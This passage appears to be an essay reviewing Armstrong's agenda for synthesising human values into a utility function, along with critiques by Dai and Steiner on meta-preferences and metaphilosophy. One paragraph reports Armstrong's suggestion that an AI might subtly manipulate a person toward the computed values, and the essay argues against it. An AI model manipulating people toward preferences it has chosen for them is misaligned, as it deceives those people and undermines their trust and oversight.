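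The regress can be stopped, but the result depends on which stopping rule is used. A commenter on Armstrong's post *A theory of human values* accepted that people must at some point hand over control to a framework or reflection procedure specified in advance. The commenter did not find it obvious that Armstrong's view was far from that point, but saw many open questions, including how to do the synthesis itself.

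### Rejecting the answer

Armstrong thinks that formal paradoxes, in which a preference explicitly contradicts itself, can probably be solved with some version of *logical uncertainty*, which assigns probabilities to logical statements whose truth is not yet known. He worries more about people's ordinary dislike of being told what to do. If an AI announces, "This is what you really prefer," many people will answer "No!" whatever it has computed. This resembles a preference to reject any U_H that any process produces, which no U_H can satisfy.

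In 2018 Armstrong suggested that if a person would object equally to every result, the AI could ignore the objection, because it doesn't favour any option. If the person would object more to some results than to others, the AI could count the objection against those results and weigh it against the person's other values. In the agenda, he adds that people may be objecting to how the AI imposed the result rather than to its content. He suggests involving the person by having the AI construct a first U_H and refine it through further contact with them. He expects a person's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting that person into someone who wants U_H.

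Armstrong also writes that if the designers are confident that U_H is fairly safe, they might want the AI to manipulate the person subtly towards it. When a commenter asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent and that a rebellious impulse could make U_H unstable. The commenter proposed letting people change their U_H when they wanted to, since they might learn over time that being capricious with the AI did not serve them well. The commenter added that if people discovered the AI was manipulating them, they would trust it less and want to rebel even more.

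The commenter's objection is strong, and Armstrong's own standard supports it. Many people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, and an adequate U_H would have to give that preference strong influence. Steering also removes a source of evidence, because a person's acceptance of U_H through conversation gives some reason to think it fits them only if the AI didn't engineer that acceptance. Armstrong restricts hypotheticals to one step to keep this kind of influence out of the data, so it would be strange to allow it after the calculation.

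A person's meta-preferences can also give the AI an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose the weight a person will give some value in the future is equally likely to be 0 or 100, so the AI uses 50. Either way, the person will disagree with the AI. If they want to agree with the utility function it computes, the AI can satisfy that wish by pushing their future weight towards 50. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* notes that this might not always be possible, and that the person might find it dubious.

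People can rebel in a similar way as time passes, without any announcement from an AI. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong describes people who rail against their past selves because their earlier preferences still constrain them. He calls this a partial version of the same problem and says that methods of this kind need to solve it somehow.

### Judgement from outside

Global meta-preferences let the designers judge U_H without first turning their concerns into weights. Armstrong acknowledges that this looks perverse, since U_H is by definition a synthesis of H's preferences and it is unclear what other standard could make it a disaster. He answers that some concerns do not fit the form of a comparison inside a mental model.

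One idea is that there could be an "indescribable hellworld", a world that is terrible in a way nobody could explain to us. People who reassure themselves that no such world is possible are assuming that explanation can reveal every disaster. A separate argument is that incoherent preferences do people little harm. If that is true, the designers can let U_H follow a person's quirks more closely, but someone has to decide whether the argument holds, and giving a preference a weight does not settle that.

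Armstrong suggests that the designers choose a few criteria and check U_H against them, or have an AI do so during the synthesis. They could also run the procedure in complicated toy environments and look for results that surprise them. He thinks a final check on the outcome, which he calls a "Last Judge", is a sensible precaution, especially where an error would do more harm than perfection would do good. He warns against using this stage to add preferences that belong in the synthesis.

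This stage relies mainly on the designers' judgement, even though the preferences in U_H are H's. For example, Armstrong discussed moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with someone who felt strongly that such facts should prevail if they exist. He said the synthesis would give this feeling a large but not dominating role. To make it dominate, someone would have to put it into the process as a global meta-preference.

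Giving H the final check would respect H's authority, but an H who dislikes being told what to want might reject every result. A designer can avoid that reaction, but may reject a selfish person's U_H merely for being selfish, although Armstrong defines disaster by H's own values. Designers who can only reject results still have wide influence over U_H if they repeatedly adjust the method and try again, because they are selecting among possible versions of it. The check is easiest to defend for disasters that both H and the designers would recognise. It is least reliable for an indescribable hellworld, which neither could detect.

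### Repeated self-revision

Armstrong's procedure applies a person's meta-preferences to a snapshot of that person. But people revise themselves repeatedly, and each revision can change the meta-preferences that guide the next. For example, someone who develops more empathy may then want to change themselves differently than before.

In his talk on meta-preferences, Steiner compared preference change to water flowing downhill. Each place in the landscape is a set of preferences, and the slope represents the changes a person with those preferences would make. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisably human but has some updated preferences and is perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run into a river and out to the ocean, a "boring state" that many different starting points lead to and that retains no trace of them. One commenter mentioned a theory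 that agents who follow their meta-preferences might end up obsessed with a single goal, which would be such an ocean.

The picture suggests that an AI helping people revise themselves should allow changes that lead to nearby lakes and avoid those that lead to the ocean. This rule assumes that people move gradually. Steiner pointed out that real actions can change a person abruptly, with suicide as an extreme case. Reading a textbook may also alter someone's meta-preferences in ways unrelated to what they hoped to learn. If a single step can carry a person across the landscape, the slope no longer shows where they will end up, and a nearby lake is not obviously safer than a distant one.

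Steiner considered averaging over the many self-altering actions a person might take, but doubted that this would smooth out the jumps. A richer description of people might work better. Neural networks can turn one face into another through a series of recognisable faces, and perhaps a similar description of minds could connect two very different sets of preferences by small, recognisably human steps.

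Daniel Kokotajlo, who was in the audience, thought the picture could allow for jumps. If someone could reach a seemingly distant basin in one jump, perhaps it was not far away after all, and so not so bad from that person's point of view. Steiner more or less agreed that the picture could allow for jumps, but he was reluctant to call a change small just because it took one jump, since how to measure distance was "exactly the problem".

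## Can people's meta-preferences do the philosophical work?

Armstrong leaves many philosophical questions to the person whose preferences the AI combines. Apart from the default method and the designers' checks, only that person's meta-preferences determine the answers to questions such as how much consistency matters and whether a good argument should outweigh a gut feeling. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, doubts that most people's meta-preferences are good enough for this. He began arguing this in a March 2019 comment on one of Armstrong's posts, three months before the agenda appeared.

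### Terrible meta-preferences

Dai started with metaethics, the question of what moral judgements are and whether any are true independently of what people think. He read Armstrong's plan as assuming that none are. But if moral realism is correct and the true theory is total hedonic utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by total pleasure minus pain, Armstrong's method might devote only a small share of the universe's resources to maximising that total. Dai would count that as a terrible outcome. He was very uncertain about metaethics and did not want a plan that committed everyone to one answer.

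Armstrong replied that he would defer to a metaethical theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought such reasons were very unlikely to appear. If strong evidence for moral facts turned up, the designers could add it to the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their preferences respond. He thought either change would be a small shift from one adequate outcome to another.

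This exchange reflects a disagreement about what counts as a disaster. Armstrong thinks people would find much shorter lives or a totalitarian takeover very bad, even with compensating gains elsewhere, but are much less troubled by falling short of the best possible future. Dai said he didn't think this was true of him, and Armstrong replied that Dai might not be the most typical person. For a total utilitarian, a pleasant future that makes good use of only a thousandth of the available resources loses nearly all the possible value.

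Dai then wrote that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences", and that others at least have different ones, which would probably lead to different object-level preferences. If moral realism is true, these can't all be right. He concluded that on realist views, and on some relativist ones, a good outcome requires "metaphilosophical paternalism", which Armstrong's scheme lacks. This seems to mean that someone would have to ensure that reasoning about values is sound, even for people whose own standards of reasoning are poor. One example might be a person who wants a single charismatic leader to settle every moral question for them.

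Armstrong responded to the objection that people's meta-preferences can be terrible by saying that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. He added that he was writing up a way to avoid meta-preferences that are ignorant yet confident.

Someone has to decide which cases these are. The person usually can't, because people with a terrible meta-preference tend to think it is a good one. Leaving the decision to the ordinary weights just repeats the standard synthesis, where a strong but bad meta-preference still has a strong effect. If the designers decide, they are practising the paternalism that Dai said was missing, without an account of good reasoning to guide them. A rule against ignorance could work for ignorance of facts, such as the follower's belief that the leader has never made a false prediction. It is harder to apply to philosophical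 ignorance, because calling someone ignorant about the value of consistency assumes an answer to how much consistency matters.

Favouring object-level preferences isn't always safer, either. When someone has racist instincts and wishes to lose them, the meta-preference is the better judgement. And if there are moral facts, people's object-level preferences may be no better a guide to those facts than their meta-preferences are.

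Armstrong replied to the point that different values can't all be right by saying that moral realism is ill-defined. Some versions allow humans and AIs to have different moral facts, so perhaps different humans could too. The only version he found coherent relies on acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate reach a kind of bargain by reasoning about one another. That version would still need a synthesis of each individual's preferences first. This answers a realist who accepts one of those versions, but Dai was worried that the moral facts might be the same for everyone.

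### The MacAskill example

Dai said he would be less concerned if the AI applied Armstrong's method to someone like William MacAskill, a moral philosopher. But MacAskill, as Dai understands him, wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. An AI that followed this wish would have to continue the philosophy in a way MacAskill would recognise as good. Dai therefore thought that extracting the meta-preference correctly was equivalent to learning metaphilosophy from MacAskill. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well.) He asked how Armstrong planned to do that with machine learning.

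Armstrong saw two ways for the AI to find a metaphilosophy that MacAskill would accept. It could simulate MacAskill until the simulated philosopher thought he had found a good one, or it could search for a description of metaphilosophy to which MacAskill would say yes. But a powerful search for a "yes" may find a description that is persuasive instead of correct. Armstrong expected his own system to do neither. It would most likely produce a result that MacAskill would find ad hoc and less unified than he would like, though he could more or less see the reasons for it. Armstrong called this the "adequate" part of the process.

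Armstrong's reply shows that he declines to pursue Dai's aim. The reply may not even meet his own standard, which requires that strong values keep a strong influence. An extra free afternoon partly satisfies a wish for more leisure, but a patchwork answer partly satisfies a wish for the correct answer only if it is close to correct, and judging whether it is close takes philosophy.

Armstrong has a reason for declining. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he suggested defining philosophers as people with particularly strong meta-values for consistency, simplicity and logic. The AI could then include philosophy by predicting how a person would react to thought experiments, as it predicts their other reactions. Armstrong described this as automating some of philosophy, though it did not address what we can know or what exists. The same approach could also cover the first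 steps of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

Armstrong warned, however, that giving philosophy more weight makes the result more elegant but also more likely to go disastrously wrong by losing key parts of human values. His example of an elegant answer that ignores vast parts of what people value is hedonic utilitarianism, which Dai had supposed might be true. The two disagree about whether it is more dangerous to give philosophy too much weight or too little.

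Dai could accept the warning and still reject the definition. A person's views can be consistent, simple and logical but wrong, and philosophers often revise their views about which kinds of consistency matter. A list of their tastes at one moment leaves out how they make those revisions.

### Extending a value to every possible world

The day after Armstrong posted the agenda, Dai left a comment disputing Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. Dai wrote that he values positive conscious experience but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He thought this was a very hard philosophical problem and did not see how standard machine learning could solve it.

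Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task "at all". He said the problem belonged in a different part of the agenda, on symbol grounding, which connects the concepts in a person's mental models to things in the world. He also wondered whether partial preferences need to cover every possible world before the AI combines them.

Moving the problem to another part of the agenda doesn't make it easier. How people use the word "table" settles nearly every case, but how they use "conscious" doesn't settle whether an insect or a learning algorithm has experiences, and a person asked a short question about it may have no stable answer. Leaving such cases out of the preference would avoid forcing an answer, but an AI that can create new kinds of minds would then lack guidance in the cases where guidance matters most.

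The agenda's general argument for optimism doesn't help much here. Armstrong reasons that if humans can clearly see that an outcome conflicts with their preferences, such as a world that avoids painful relationships by ending all relationships, then a very intelligent AI can see it too. This argument covers only mistakes that people would recognise. An AI with a wrong theory of consciousness could fill the universe with systems that seem happy but feel nothing, and people might never notice.

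Armstrong later made this kind of extension his main subject. In 2022 he co-founded Aligned AI to work on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept from the situations where someone learned it to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. When the concept is a goal or a preference, he calls this *value extrapolation*. For example, if every smiling face in a set of training pictures also carries the word "happy", the label could refer to the smile or to the word, and an AI should consider both readings when it processes a picture with only one of them. This addresses Dai's problem more directly than the 2019 agenda did. It can show that "conscious" has several possible extensions, but someone still has to choose among them, or at least say how to choose.

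### Why philosophy is hard to teach by example

Dai wrote in the same comment that humans use philosophical reasoning to deal with unfamiliar cases. He suggested that if we better understood what we are doing when we do philosophy, we might be able to program or teach an AI to do it. He had set out the difficulties in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019).

In that post Dai describes philosophy as how people approach questions they have no established method for answering. It seems able to tackle almost any problem, but it is extremely slow. He compares it to a *general Turing machine*, an idealised computer that may keep editing its output forever. Such a machine solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct, but an observer never knows whether the current output is final. Philosophers are in a similar position, since a new argument can always overturn the present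 view.

One might try to train an AI to imitate the process. Dai explains why he expects this to be hard by dividing philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- evaluating the ones already proposed
- updating a hidden mental state, in response to past arguments, that changes how the person does the other two

An AI might learn to evaluate arguments from examples of human verdicts, and then search for the arguments that score best. Dai thinks this has some chance of working. But good new ideas are rare, so there is little data for training an AI to propose them, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Without a deeper understanding of philosophy, he sees no way to be confident that an AI that leaves out these two activities would avoid disaster in the long run.

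A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning held back from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be some reason for confidence. Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of philosophical problems that nobody had yet discovered. He preferred to put excellent researchers in a safe environment with no time pressure, where they could choose when to delegate to other reasoning processes.

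Another commenter doubted that people could solve metaphilosophy before solving a good number of ordinary philosophical problems, arguing that you must already know a lot about a question to know that a procedure would answer it. Dai thought metaphilosophy might be easier than the particular problems. He did not expect anyone to solve it before human-level AI arrived, and said work on it had a small chance of a large benefit.

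### Locking in values too early

U_H is a snapshot, so in Dai's comparison, an AI that maximises it has copied the machine's output while the machine is still running. Dai calls this *value lock-in*, in which competitive pressure leads people to fix their values in powerful AI systems before they know how to reason well about those values. He argued that without a race to build such systems, nobody would need a scheme like Armstrong's.

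One commenter in the March 2019 thread thought people must at some point hand control to a procedure fixed in advance, and wondered whether we would know by then that we had found the right metaphilosophy. Dai had a small hope that a solution would seem clearly right to most philosophically sophisticated people, much as there is now wide agreement on the methods of mathematics and science, which were once confusing. Failing that, he thought we would probably need global coordination to remove the pressure.

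The commenter's point limits what Dai can ask for, because researchers in a safe environment also need rules about who takes part and when to stop, and someone has to set those rules beforehand. But a group that is still deliberating can revise its rules, whereas people may be able to change little once an AI is maximising U_H. Armstrong allows for refining U_H through contact with the person, which helps only if the AI does not treat the first version as final.

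### Steiner's distrust of meta-reasoning

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner doubts people's meta-preferences for a reason that does not depend on moral realism. He observes that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI put them into practice. If he doesn't trust an AI, more steps of meta-reasoning make him trust it even less. A bad rule for combining preferences can affect all of U_H, not just the one part that a bad object-level preference would affect.

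Steiner agrees that Armstrong's scheme needs meta-reasoning, and attributes this to how the scheme collects information. Each one-step hypothetical consults a version of the person who doesn't remember the other questions. The answers don't fit together, so the AI must ask more isolated questions about how to reconcile them. Steiner would have the AI build an explicit model of the person and get consistency from that. But people can interpret one another in many ways, and an AI that models a person as the person wants would again need that person's meta-preferences.

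In the discussion below the post, Steiner said he did not trust humans to tell an AI what to do with the long-term future, because they contradict themselves and have far too little time to think. His opponent asked whether a faithful digital copy of a benevolent person would produce a good outcome. If no human can be trusted even then, the opponent argued, humans can't be trusted to build a safe AI either. This argument has some force against Dai too, since any metaphilosophy would come from human philosophers. But it concerns benevolent people with time to reflect, and Armstrong's hypotheticals exclude long reflection to avoid manipulation.

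### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people for judgements close to standard meta-preferences. Their 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

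GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what they would attend to when answering, and summarised each interview in a "values card". It steered people away from slogans by asking about choices they had made or people they admired. About 97% of participants got a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers used "wiser" to mean that someone who had learned to choose by the new value would no longer need the old one, because the new value clarified what had mattered in the old one or balanced it against other values. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values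 and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

Participants later saw where their own value ranked, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers also ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for beating values that have themselves beaten others. On the abortion question, they looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value, appearing in 22% of these conversations. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

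These results count against the most pessimistic reading of Dai and Steiner. People with different politics often agreed about which value was an improvement, and some seem to have recognised the worth of a value drawn from experience they lacked. Of Dai's three activities, GPT-4 did the proposing and the participants did the evaluating.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Telling other participants the same stories in reverse would help measure this effect. 500 people judging three stories each can give at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The researchers also left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of cases, and ignored the arrows in the cycle.

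Even with better data, agreement among Americans would not show that the favoured values are correct, which is what a moral realist wants to know. The study also has little bearing on synthesis meta-preferences, the kind that worries Steiner most, because participants said what a chatbot should consider when giving advice, not how an AI should combine their own preferences.

### The dispute since 2019

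Four years after the exchange with Armstrong, Dai reported in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that he was not making much progress by himself and that almost nobody else was working on the problem. Of four people he knew and described, one expected the first aligned AI to make human uploading possible and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their time on something else.

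A commenter doubted that there is any "correct" metaphilosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. If there is no correct metaphilosophy, Armstrong's reliance on each person's own standards looks much more reasonable, because there are no correct standards for them to fall short of. Another commenter pointed out that the question would still be urgent, because people would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to smarter agents, who could not discover a correct answer for them.

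Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Dai for its podcast in June 2026. One topic was whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai's 2019 post suggests why philosophical competence might lag. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, but no fixed number of rounds of argument is sure to settle a philosophical one, so developers have no comparable test for training or grading an AI's philosophy.

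In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also regards this lack of verification as the biggest part of the challenge, but is more hopeful that AI can do good philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) agrees with Dai that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, but rejects the stronger claim that people must build AIs they would trust to rule the universe. He still thinks an AI's philosophy matters, but that it is less important to get all of it right before anyone uses the system.

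Experts may not agree on what success would look like. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and gave interviews about AI. As they became more familiar with the technology and recognised its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see what the systems lacked, or raised the standard as the systems approached it. It is hard to tell which from so small a group, but a developer who wanted to train an AI on philosophers' verdicts would need to know.

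Another episode of the Forethought podcast discussed the risk that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. Armstrong's designers would face this risk when they check U_H for surprising results. A strange result may be the kind of error Armstrong fears, where philosophy has overridden most of what a person values, or it may be an insight the person would have reached after another twenty years of thought.
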